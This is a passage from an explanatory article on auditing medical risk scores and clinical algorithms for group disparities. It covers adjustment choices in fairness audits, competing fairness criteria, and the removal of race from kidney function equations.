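Thoma and colleagues also looked at why some people with scores below 10% were admitted or died. External causes, such as accidents and self-harm, accounted for a larger share of these admissions and deaths than of admissions and deaths overall, particularly for men and people under 25. Respiratory illness accounted for a smaller share. Health records contain many signs of lung disease but few that predict an accident. If accidents are more common in one group, more of its low-scoring members will be admitted,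 even if the score makes the best possible use of the records. The kind of illness may therefore matter here as it does for X-rays, and adjusting for age, sex and deprivation only partly accounts for it.

Thoma and colleagues do not recommend changing SPARRA to equalize its error rates. They argue that this would make the score worse at predicting admissions and that equal rates have "no obvious advantage to population well-being". The score was well calibrated in most groups, so a doctor who wants to find the patients most likely to be admitted should use the same cutoff for everyone. This does not show whether the reviews reach the people who would benefit most. The audit did not examine what doctors did with the scores, so Thoma and colleagues accept that they cannot say whether any group was disadvantaged.

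### A system that approves treatment

In March 2026, Selvaraj and colleagues audited the system that their company, Anterior, sells to insurers. Adjustment changed the estimated gaps less in this audit than in the others. The system disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of cases involving women and 6.3% of those involving men. The gaps by age and by type of insurance, a proxy for socioeconomic status, were no larger. After adjustment for the guideline and one other characteristic, these gaps stayed below one percentage point, and their confidence intervals lay well within the audit's 5-point tolerance.

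The rates were 6.7% for non-White patients and 7.3% for White patients, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just inside the tolerance. But so few cases had a recorded race that the test had only about a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The adjusted interval extended just beyond the tolerance, so the result was inconclusive. If Selvaraj and colleagues had stopped at the unadjusted interval, they might have reported that the system treated the races alike.

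Even a conclusive result would have shown only that the system agreed with the nurses equally often for each group. If the nurses were stricter with some patients than with others, a system that copied them perfectly would still have an error rate of zero for every group.

### Comparing the effects of adjustment

| Audit | Gap | Held fixed | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
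| Glocker and colleagues | Sick patients called healthy, Black minus White | Age and prevalence | Stanford 3 points, Boston 6 | Stanford 0, Boston 1 |
| Glocker and colleagues | Effusions missed, Black minus White | Age and prevalence | Stanford 6 points, Boston 5 | Stanford 6, Boston 5 |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | False alarms, highest minus lowest racial group | Hospital | 21 points (median) | 9 points (median) |
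| Thoma and colleagues | False omission rate, urban minus rural | Age, sex and deprivation | Higher in urban areas | Narrower |
| Thoma and colleagues | False omission rate, mainland minus island | Age, sex and deprivation | Higher on the mainland | Wider |
| Thoma and colleagues | False discovery rates | Age, sex and deprivation | Differed in most comparisons | Almost unchanged |
| Selvaraj and colleagues | Disagreement with nurses, by race | Guideline and sex | Under 1 point | Under 1 point, less precise |

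The sizes of these changes can't be compared across audits, because the audits measured different errors and held different variables fixed. Comparisons within an audit are more informative. Matching patients on age and prevalence nearly eliminated the racial gap for one X-ray label but left the gap for another unchanged, even though the same network predicted both. In Scotland, the same adjustment moved two gaps in the false omission rate in opposite directions. An auditor therefore cannot assume that age explains a gap in one kind of error just because it explained a gap in another.

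The variable that reduced a gap was sometimes the hospital rather than a characteristic of the patient. Comparing patients within one hospital more than halved the racial gap in false alarms. A hospital's equipment, its labelling and the patients it admits can all affect a model's errors, and in an audit that pools several hospitals, some of these effects will appear as racial differences.

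## Which patient characteristics an audit may hold fixed

Thoma and colleagues held age, sex and deprivation fixed in their Scottish audit, while Glocker and colleagues matched X-ray patients only on age and disease prevalence. Neither choice followed from the data. Researchers who study health disparities have argued for over twenty years about which differences to adjust for, mostly in work on treatment and spending. Their answers also apply to a risk score if the patients it flags receive care, because the patients it misses then go without that care.

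In an invented example, 2,000 patients in each of two ethnic groups had an emergency admission. Group A is the disadvantaged group. The score misses more of the younger patients, who have had fewer illnesses, and more of the patients in deprived districts, who see doctors less often and so have less in their records.

| Age and district | Group A: admissions | Group A: missed | Group B: admissions | Group B: missed |
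|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, less deprived | 700 | 41% | 480 | 40% |
| Younger, more deprived | 700 | 51% | 120 | 50% |
| Older, less deprived | 300 | 21% | 1,120 | 20% |
| Older, more deprived | 300 | 31% | 280 | 30% |
| All | 2,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 28% |

The unadjusted gap in miss rates is 12 percentage points. If half of the patients in each group were younger, the score would miss 36% in group A and 32% in group B, a gap of 4 points. Among patients who match on both age and deprivation, the gap is 1 point. The disparity could be any of these three gaps, depending on how it is defined.

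### The Institute of Medicine's definition

In 1999, the US Congress asked the Institute of Medicine to study racial and ethnic differences in care. The resulting report, *Unequal Treatment* (2003), defines a disparity as a difference in the quality of care that is "not due to access-related factors or clinical needs, preferences, and appropriateness of intervention".

If one group has fewer heart operations because it has less heart disease, or because its patients understood the operation and declined it, the difference is not a disparity. A preference justifies a difference only if it rests on a full and accurate understanding of the options, so if patients refuse an operation because a doctor explained it badly, the difference may still be a disparity.

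The committee excluded access-related factors, such as insurance and income, because Congress had asked about the differences that remain after accounting for them. But it called it artificial to separate these factors from race, because race, income and access to care are so closely linked in the United States. If deprivation affects care through access, the literal definition removes its contribution, and the disparity in the example is 1 point.

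Later researchers have often dropped this exclusion. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) took the definition to cover any difference in treatment or access that health status and preferences do not justify. They applied it to outpatient mental health care, using a national survey of 9,585 people to model whether people used any care and how much was spent on it. They then transformed the whole distribution of health status among Black and Latino respondents to resemble that of White respondents, but left income unchanged.

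If Latino patients receive less care because they are poorer, this method counts the shortfall as part of the disparity. A regression that also controlled for income would exclude it. McGuire and colleagues therefore found larger disparities with this method than with competing ones.

Their method gives a disparity of 4 points in the example if age counts as part of health status. Researchers commonly treat it that way. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a study of dementia diagnosis, follows the Institute's definition and adjusts for age, gender, other illnesses, cognition and difficulty with everyday tasks.

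Patients in deprived districts have less complete records, so an auditor who also matched on recorded illness would compare them with healthier people whose records look the same. This would remove part of the effect of deprivation that McGuire and colleagues meant to keep.

### Allowable variables

Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, asks researchers to state which variables are allowable, meaning that differences in them do not count as part of the disparity. The auditor standardizes only for these. For missed admissions, the disparity between groups a and b is:

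Σ_c P(missed | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c) − Σ_c P(missed | A = b, C = c) × P(C = c)

Here C contains only the allowable variables, and every probability is among patients who had an admission. P(C = c) is the distribution in the two groups combined. An auditor can get the same result by giving each patient in group a this weight:

P(A = a) / P(A = a | C = c)

In the example, group A has half of admissions overall, but 70% of those among younger patients and 30% of those among older ones. If age is the only allowable variable, each younger patient in group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each older one gets 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. Group A's weighted miss rate is 36%. The same calculation for group B gives 32%, so the disparity is 4 percentage points.

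Jackson gives three considerations for deciding which variables are allowable. One is whether anyone can change the variable or respond to its effects. Researchers often adjust for age and sex because nobody can change them, but a health service can adapt its care to both. Jackson suggests that not adjusting for such a variable makes most sense when the variable puts the marginalized group at a disadvantage. In the example, group A is younger and the score misses younger people more often. If developers could fix this by finding better predictors for younger people, an auditor could reasonably treat age as non-allowable and report the disparity as 12 points.

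The opposite happens with high blood pressure, which is harder to control in older people. Black patients in the United States are typically younger than White patients, so not adjusting for age would hide some of the disparity in blood pressure control.

The choice also depends on what Jackson calls the social contract, the criteria that society accepts for distributing a good. Medical ethics requires treatment to depend on clinical need, so a decision to strengthen a patient's blood pressure treatment may take account of age, sex, current blood pressure and diabetes, but not education or private insurance. If access to a review with a family doctor should also depend on clinical need, deprivation is not an allowable characteristic to hold fixed, and 1 point understates the disparity.

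The choice of characteristics to hold fixed also depends on what the measure is for. If a regulator ranks clinics without adjusting for how ill their patients were on arrival, the clinics have a reason to turn complicated patients away. Similarly, a regulator judging a single practice might hold deprivation fixed and report a gap of 1 point, because the practice cannot make its district richer. That figure would be a poor measure of the whole health service, because the service can send more doctors to deprived districts.

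Jackson's framework can therefore support any of the three figures. Its advantage is that the auditor has to defend the choice openly, whereas many statistical methods have a choice built in. Standard methods for mediation analysis, for example, treat every variable in the model as allowable. Jackson separates the variables that define the disparity from those needed to estimate what an intervention would achieve. A researcher estimating what better treatment would achieve has to control for education and insurance, because they may affect both treatment and blood pressure, but that is no reason to subtract their contribution from the disparity.

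### What a race coefficient means after adjustment

A linear regression of missed admissions on group, age and deprivation would give a coefficient of 1 point for group A. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding and mediating variables*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) interpret such a coefficient as the gap that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of deprivation. Reading the coefficient this way does not require imagining a change in a patient's race, as calling it the effect of ethnicity would.

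On this account, the disparity among patients of the same age is 4 points. Equalizing deprivation would remove 3 of those points and leave 1. The 3 points are still part of the disparity, and the calculation shows how much a policy on deprivation might reduce it.

This interpretation assumes that the analysis has controlled for everything that affects both deprivation and the chance of being missed. If long illnesses make people poor and also change how well the score detects them, reducing poverty might have a smaller effect than the regression implies. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues note that when a study measures socioeconomic position badly, the coefficient for race can also include some of its effect. For example, an auditor who knows only a patient's district may attribute a difference to ethnicity when it is due to household income.

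If holding a variable fixed shrinks a disparity, that variable may also show where to intervene. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a study of emergency surgery in which holding the hospital fixed substantially reduced the estimated disparity between Black and White patients. This suggested that improving particular hospitals could help, which is a reason to report the disparity both with and without the hospital held fixed.

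### Omitting a relevant variable and including a misleading one

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors in adjusted comparisons. One is omitted-variable bias, which occurs when the analysis leaves out something relevant that differs between the groups. If a bank considers applicants' payment history but the researchers have no record of it, they may find discrimination where there is none.

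Included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, occurs when an analysis hides a disparity by controlling for a factor that the decision had no good reason to use. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees but had little to do with how well people did the job. Comparing only employees with the same schooling would have made the racial gap in promotions look smaller, even though the diploma rule caused the gap.

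It can be hard to tell which error is the greater danger. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) examines 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston. Before adjustment, the odds of admission to hospital were 0.44 times as high for Black children as for White children. Matching on patient characteristics, including age, insurance, deprivation and earlier diagnoses, raised this odds ratio to 0.56. Also matching on visit details, including the urgency score staff assign soon after arrival, raised it to 0.77.

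But after adjustment for what staff probably knew at the time, they were also less likely to rate Black children as emergencies, with odds 0.70 times those for White children. An analysis without the urgency score would exaggerate the disparity if the Black children were less ill in ways that the records omit, while an analysis with the score would hide part of the disparity if staff underrated their illness. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, found a similar pattern among adults, with odds of an urgent rating 0.76 times as high for Black patients. By the standard of McGuire and colleagues, even the analysis that produced the figure of 0.56 for children adjusts for too much, because it holds insurance and deprivation fixed.

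### Adjusting only for risk

Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including race.
2. Compare how often people in different groups receive the decision, controlling only for this estimated risk.
3. Test how far the result would change if an unrecorded factor had influenced both the decision and the outcome.

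Other variables then affect the comparison only to the extent that they predict risk. For example, a diploma that does not predict job performance would have no effect.

They tried the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York, where officers may frisk people they suspect of carrying a weapon. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for White pedestrians. Controlling for everything recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to 1.2, but controlling only for the estimated chance of carrying a weapon raised it to about 2.

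The full regression controlled for behaviour such as "furtive movements", which was correlated with race but a poor predictor of weapons. The risk-adjusted figure was higher than the raw one because the White pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, against 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians). The disparity remained when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

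In an audit of a risk score, risk-adjusted regression treats the flag as the decision. It can find problems that adjusting for age would miss. In the busy road example, younger people in group A and older people in group B had the same 15% risk of an admission, but the score flagged only those in group B. Risk-adjusted regression would reveal this, provided that the auditor estimated risk separately from the score. If the auditor used the score itself as the estimate, patients with equal estimated risk would always receive the same decision, so the regression could never detect a disparity.

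Risk-adjusted regression would not produce any of the three figures in the invented example, because it compares how often the score flags patients with the same risk, whereas all three figures compare patients who had an admission. An auditor would need data on patients without an admission to run the regression. If people in deprived districts have a higher risk than their sparse records suggest, and the auditor's model captures this, the score's failure to flag them counts towards the disparity.

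### Risk learned from a biased outcome

The method suits police searches because the goal is clear and an officer either finds a weapon or does not. Medical records often provide a worse measure of what matters. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a care-management algorithm that selected patients by predicted cost. An auditor who also used cost as the outcome would find little or no racial disparity in automatic selection among patients with the same estimated cost. Yet Black patients at the cutoff were sicker than White patients.

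Under-recording causes the same problem. Suppose records capture every case of a disease in group B but only three quarters of the cases in group A. A patient in group A with a recorded risk of 15% has a true risk of 20%. A practice that gives the same care to everyone with the same recorded risk will pass the test, even though patients in group A need a higher true risk to get that care. Adding group membership to the risk model does not help, for the same reason that adding race did not help the cost model.

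The third step does not correct this either, because it allows for unrecorded factors that influence decisions and outcomes but assumes that the outcomes themselves are right. An auditor who knows roughly how many cases go unrecorded could adjust for them, for example by comparing patients in group A at a recorded risk of 15% with patients in group B at 20%. Using a better outcome measure would be safer. If the auditor of the care-management algorithm had estimated the risk of serious illness instead of cost, the same regression would probably have found the disparity.

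## Whether a gap explained by age or illness is still unfair

In the invented example with three possible disparities, holding age fixed cut the gap in missed admissions from 12 percentage points to 4. Someone who wants to leave the other 8 points out of the disparity can argue as follows:

1. A gap is unfair only if the score treats patients worse because of their group.
2. These 8 points arise wholly from another variable, age.
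3. Age properly bears on clinical need.
4. The 8 points are therefore not unfair.

The premise about need rules out variables that there is no good reason to use in the decision, such as the diploma in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Anyone who thinks the 8 points are unfair has to reject at least one of the three premises.

### Beigang's matched groups

The philosopher Fabian Beigang built a version of this argument into the fairness criteria. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) describes his 2023 proposal to test equalized odds and predictive parity (equal positive predictive values) on groups that match in their other characteristics.

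*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) adapts one of his examples to criminal trials. Suppose courts treat youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. They will wrongly convict a larger share of innocent Muslims in a county where Muslims are younger than Christians, and a larger share of innocent Christians in a county where Muslims are older. If unequal error rates proved bias, the same rule would be biased against Muslims in the first county and Christians in the second, even though it never uses religion and changing a defendant's religion would not change the verdict.

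Matching is also meant to remove the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity, which arises when base rates differ. In the exact-score example, half of group A but only a fifth of group B was old. If the auditor draws a sample from group B in which half the patients are old, the outcome rate is 25% in both group A and the sample. In both, the practice then catches 80% of outcomes, wrongly treats 40% of patients without the outcome, and has a positive predictive value of 40%.

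This works because age accounts for the whole difference in base rates. In the busy road example, pollution made admissions more common in group A at every age, so the base rates would still differ after matching on age, and the conflict would remain.

Honenberger and colleagues also summarize Beigang's view as implying that a truly unfair system would fail both criteria to the same extent on perfectly matched groups. Equal base rates do not imply this. Suppose that 20% of patients in each of two matched groups have the outcome. In the first group, the score flags 80% of patients with the outcome and 20% of those without it. In the second, it flags 40% and 10%. The positive predictive value is 50% in both groups, but the score misses 20% of cases in the first and 60% in the second. Matching can make the two criteria compatible, but an auditor still has to check both.

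Honenberger and colleagues used 8,732 COMPAS records to pair Black defendants with White defendants who had the same sex, age, charge and number of earlier convictions. Matching reduced the racial gap in false positive rates from 22 percentage points to 8, the gap in false negative rates from 20 to 6, and the gap in positive predictive value from 5 to 3. Black defendants still had a higher false positive rate, which strengthened the researchers' confidence that COMPAS violates equalized odds.

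However, about 51% of the matched pairs had no earlier convictions, compared with 29% of the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times. So part of the fall may reflect which defendants had a match.

### Treatment because of group, and harm to the group

In the invented example, the score misses 800 patients in group A and 560 in group B. Age accounts for 160 of the extra 240 in group A, but those 160 patients go without a review just as the other 80 do. If group A already has worse health, the extra missed admissions add to its disadvantage, whatever caused them.

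Paulus and Kent describe a corresponding split in antidiscrimination law between anticlassification, which is meant to protect individuals from biased decisions, and antisubordination, which is meant to end inequalities of status between groups. Someone who accepts antisubordination has little reason to accept that unfairness requires treating people worse because of their group.

A defender of the premise can reply that totals alone cannot make a gap unfair, because almost any way of dividing people produces one. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Brian Hedden, gives an example with people in two rooms, which Di Bello and colleagues illustrate with numbers. Each room holds 20 people. In the first, half the people have a 90% chance of committing a crime and half have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. A score that gives each person's exact chance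 and flags anyone above 50% will wrongly flag about one in ten innocent people in the first room and four in ten in the second, even though half the people in each room are innocent. Few people would call this difference unfair to the people in either room.

But rooms have no history of disadvantage, an objection that Di Bello and colleagues raise themselves. The room example shows that a gap is not always unfair, but it doesn't settle whether extra harm to a disadvantaged ethnic group is unfair. The religion example supports the premise better because religion matters socially. It shows that the courts' rule is not aimed at Muslims, but innocent Muslims in one of the counties still suffer more wrongful convictions. Unlike a court, a health service is usually responsible for a population's health as well as for the impartiality of its rules.

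The phrase "because of their group" is also ambiguous. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect with a bias somewhere along its path. Suppose employers discriminate against group A, which makes its members poorer, and the score misses poor patients more often because their records contain less. The score then has no ethnic bias, but there is an ethnic disparity in missed admissions. If group A is merely younger, and ethnicity does not affect age, then under these definitions the 8 points of the gap due to age are neither a bias nor a disparity. The 3 points due to deprivation are still a disparity.

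Di Bello and colleagues reach a similar position by combining error rates with causes. They call their criterion causal equal protection. Adapted to missed admissions, it requires:

P(missed | do(A = a), Y set to 1) = P(missed | do(A = b), Y set to 1)

Here "do" means changing a person's group and letting the rest of the causal process run, rather than selecting people who already belong to that group. Setting Y to 1 means the patient is admitted whichever group they are in. If ethnicity affects deprivation, and deprivation makes the score miss people, the two sides differ, which violates the criterion. An age difference does not violate it if ethnicity has no effect on age. Di Bello and colleagues developed it for trials and leave open whether it extends to other decisions. The criterion also requires imagining a change of race, which many researchers reject.

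Traag and Waltman reject separation as a test of fairness because a statistical condition cannot show whether an effect is justified. In one of their examples, employers discriminate by race, and a model uses people's income to predict whether they have a job. If race affects income only through employment, the model satisfies separation, yet its predictions reproduce the discrimination. In another example, race affects how often people go to church, so a model that predicts religiosity from church attendance fails separation, although nobody has done anything unjust.

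The objection that equal error rates reproduce existing injustice is weaker when a high score brings help. If discrimination has made one group ill, that group will get more reviews if the score reflects the illness. The objection is as strong as before if the records understate the illness, because the score will then reproduce the group's existing shortfall in care.

### Explained by illness, or by how the score handles illness

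Suppose a score misses 60% of admissions among patients with heart failure and 20% among other patients, in both ethnic groups. Patients with heart failure make up 40% of admissions in group A and 10% in group B, so the score misses 36% of admissions in group A and 24% in group B. Controlling for heart failure closes the gap, so it is natural to attribute all 12 points to illness.

But the gap is the product of two differences: a 30-point difference between the ethnic groups in how common heart failure is, and a 40-point difference in miss rates between patients with and without it. If developers found better predictors and cut the miss rate for patients with heart failure from 60% to 25%, the ethnic gap would fall to 1.5 points without changing anyone's health. Another variable can therefore statistically explain the whole gap while the model is still at fault, and an adjusted comparison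 will pass the model either way.

Chakradeo and colleagues report that general models underestimated the risk of heart disease in people with type 1 diabetes, which led researchers to develop a separate score for them, the Steno Type 1 Risk Engine. If type 1 diabetes were more common in one ethnic group, an audit that controlled for diabetes could have hidden the resulting gap between ethnic groups and so failed to reveal the underestimate.

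The auditor should also compare the score's errors between people with and without the illness. Pfohl and colleagues likewise recommend reporting controlled comparisons together with uncontrolled ones. But a difference between these two groups may not be due to a flaw in the model, because some admissions, such as those after accidents, are very hard to predict from health records.

A more direct test is to try to build a better model for the patients whose outcomes the score predicts poorly. If the new model makes fewer errors, some of the original errors were due to the score itself. If it does not, these patients' outcomes may be hard to predict, or the developers may lack the right information about them.

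### Need, past injustice and age

At the start of the year, a 75-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to need a review, so it makes sense for older people to have higher scores. But if both go on to have an emergency admission, the 30-year-old may have needed the review just as much. Age helps explain why the score missed the younger patient, but it doesn't make the miss less important.

A group's illnesses and age structure may result from injustice. Generations of bad housing can cause heart and lung disease, and a group may have few old members because many died early. Pfohl and colleagues note that racial groups differ in both patient features and outcomes partly because they are unequally exposed to social and structural causes of ill health.

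Di Bello and colleagues argue against treating such differences as neutral. They imagine a court that counts a poor and violent upbringing as evidence of guilt and convicts an innocent defendant from a minority group. The court treats people with the same upbringing alike. Yet without discrimination in jobs and neglect of minority districts, the defendant would probably have grown up in a richer and safer home, and would have had a lower risk of conviction. They answer the objection that society is at fault, and not the court, by arguing that people who design systems with lasting effects on others' lives have a duty to consider the society around them.

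A score that allocates care should include illness even when injustice caused it, because leaving it out would make matters worse. If heart failure were not an input, the group with more of it would get fewer reviews. Whether an auditor may subtract illness's contribution from the gap is a separate question. The argument about injustice is strong here, because the subtraction would make the effects of past discrimination look like ordinary clinical variation.

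Age is also a protected characteristic. Di Bello and colleagues note that the courts in the religion example may still be unfair to young people. Attributing an ethnic gap to age therefore replaces the question of whether the score is unfair to an ethnic group with the question of whether it is unfair to an age group. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows different treatment by age if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Giving higher scores to people at higher risk could meet that standard more easily than a high miss rate among young people that the developers never tried to reduce.

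Predictions must preserve some differences between groups to be useful. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a model of physical strength that must make the same predictions for men and women overall. It is harder to tell when a group difference is a clinical fact, and medicine has misjudged this before.

### Race in the kidney equations

Doctors cannot easily measure how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A muscular person produces more creatinine, so the same blood level can indicate healthier kidneys than it would in a less muscular person. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of race in this estimate to an equation published in 1999. The justification was that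 Black people have more muscle on average, a claim the paper calls a misconception without evidence.

The equation thus used race as a proxy for muscle, which it did not measure. The coefficient also had a statistical basis, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. But this average is a poor guide to how muscular a particular patient is. When researchers added a second blood marker, cystatin C, the adjustment for Black patients fell from 16% to 8%, so better measurement replaced part of the adjustment for race.

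The adjustment mattered most for transplants. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute (scaled to a standard body size). Suppose a White man and a Black man have the same age and creatinine, and the 2009 equation gives both 18 before adjusting for race. The White man qualifies, but the equation multiplies the Black man's estimate by 1.159, which raises it to 20.9, so he has to wait until his kidneys get worse.

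In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function. Researchers refitted the whole equation without race rather than just deleting the race multiplier. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The 2021 version gave lower estimates for people of African Surinamese and Ghanaian origin and marginally higher ones for everyone else. It classified modestly more people of African ancestry as having kidney disease, but few people overall changed category.

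American transplant centres had to use race-free estimates from July 2022. From January 2023, they also had to look for Black patients already on the list who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment. Obayemi and colleagues followed this process at a large centre in Chicago, where 274 patients were candidates for credit for extra waiting time. Of these, 109 received an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 received none because the centre could not find the old blood results needed to show they qualified. Patients with poor access to care are less likely to have such results, so a correction that depends on records may miss some of the patients the old equation harmed.

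By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a transplant. Obayemi and colleagues write that the extra time undoubtedly saved lives. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group and did not estimate how many deaths the extra time prevented. Kidneys are scarce and waiting time determines patients' places in the queue, so some other patients will have waited longer.

Lower estimates have drawbacks in drug treatment, because doctors use them to set doses. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation covering ten drugs and 340 Black patients in early cancer trials. Removing race from the 2009 equation increased the number who would be ineligible or need a dose adjustment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that removing race had a minimal effect on dosing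 and eligibility for diabetes drugs among 300 Black patients.

Whether a lower dose protects patients or deprives them of treatment depends on which estimate is closer to their true kidney function. Some critics called removing race from kidney function estimates an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Others replied that a yes/no category for race also had little scientific merit, because it ignored social differences and genetic ancestry. Paulus and Kent argue that for non-polar decisions, such as drug dosing, including race improves care for every group if race has important predictive effects that other variables don't account for.

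### From a model's inputs to an audit's controls

The race coefficient was part of a model, but the same error can enter an audit through its controls.

Suppose that in 2015 an auditor checked whether Black patients got onto the transplant list as early as equally ill White patients by comparing patients with the same estimated kidney function. The auditor would compare the Black man whose estimate was 20.9 with a White man whose estimate was also 20.9, find that neither qualified, and report no disparity. Yet the Black man had the same creatinine, age and sex as a White man who did qualify. The audit would miss this because the estimate was already adjusted for race, and that adjustment was what the auditor needed to question.

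A calculator introduced in 2007 shows a different way of mistaking circumstances for biology. It estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, and its estimates were lower for African American and Hispanic women. Chakradeo and colleagues report that the difference probably came from factors such as income, education and insurance, and that the calculator's use steered non-White women towards further surgery. Its developers removed race in 2021. An auditor who declares a score fair after holding deprivation fixed makes a similar mistake, because they treat the effect of a patient's circumstances as a clinical characteristic.

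The lesson applies less well to age. Age is recorded directly and predicts illness within every ethnic group, so an auditor can control for it without relying on an untested belief about how the groups' bodies differ. The kidney case is a better reason to distrust control variables that doctors or hospitals have already shaped, such as recorded diagnoses, urgency ratings and earlier scores. It is a poor argument for abandoning adjustment altogether, because the change that brought forward some patients' transplants may have reduced other patients' chemotherapy.

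### Choosing a remedy

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that statistical criteria should not be treated as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. If a gap is instead evidence that something may be wrong, the next step is to find its cause, because different causes need different remedies.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded outcome understates one group's need | Its members are sicker than other patients with the same recorded risk | Train the score on a better outcome |
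| The developers had too little data on some patients | A model trained on more of them makes fewer errors | Collect data on that subgroup and retrain |
| Scores are too low in one group | The score ranks its members well but underestimates their risk | Recalibrate the score or change the threshold |
| Deprivation makes people ill or keeps them from care | The score is accurate, but deprived patients have more illness or fewer visits | Provide more care in deprived districts |
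| The groups differ in age or illness | The score is accurate at each age and level of illness in both groups, and nobody has found better predictors | Leave the model as it is |

Unlike the care-management algorithm, which needed a new label, models that diagnose skin disease needed different training data. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, these models performed badly on diverse skin samples because developers had trained them on mostly White populations. Breast cancer screening uses age as its threshold, and the same paper cites research that found American programmes would have to start screening Black women ten years earlier than White women to achieve similar detection rates.

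Traag and Waltman give an example of a remedy that does not address the cause of a disparity. Suppose women do more childcare than men and employers avoid hiring people with childcare duties. A quota for women would help women without such duties get hired and make it harder for men who look after children. It would leave the unequal division of childcare unchanged, and might reinforce the idea that people who want a career should avoid childcare.

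If sparse records in deprived districts were the problem in the invented example, a separate threshold for group A would have a similar flaw. Lowering that threshold would bring more reviews to group A patients in prosperous districts, whose records are good, but it would not help the 144 group B patients in deprived districts whose admissions the score missed. Fuller records from deprived districts could help both groups.

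An auditor should check the recorded outcome before the other possible causes, because calibration, error rates and tests of a retrained model all rely on it. If the outcome is sound and the score is accurate, changing the care may still be justified. In the exact-score example, reaching the missed patients would mean offering the treatment to everybody at 10% risk, with nine needless treatments for each useful one. That ratio might be acceptable for a phone call from a nurse, but not for surgery.
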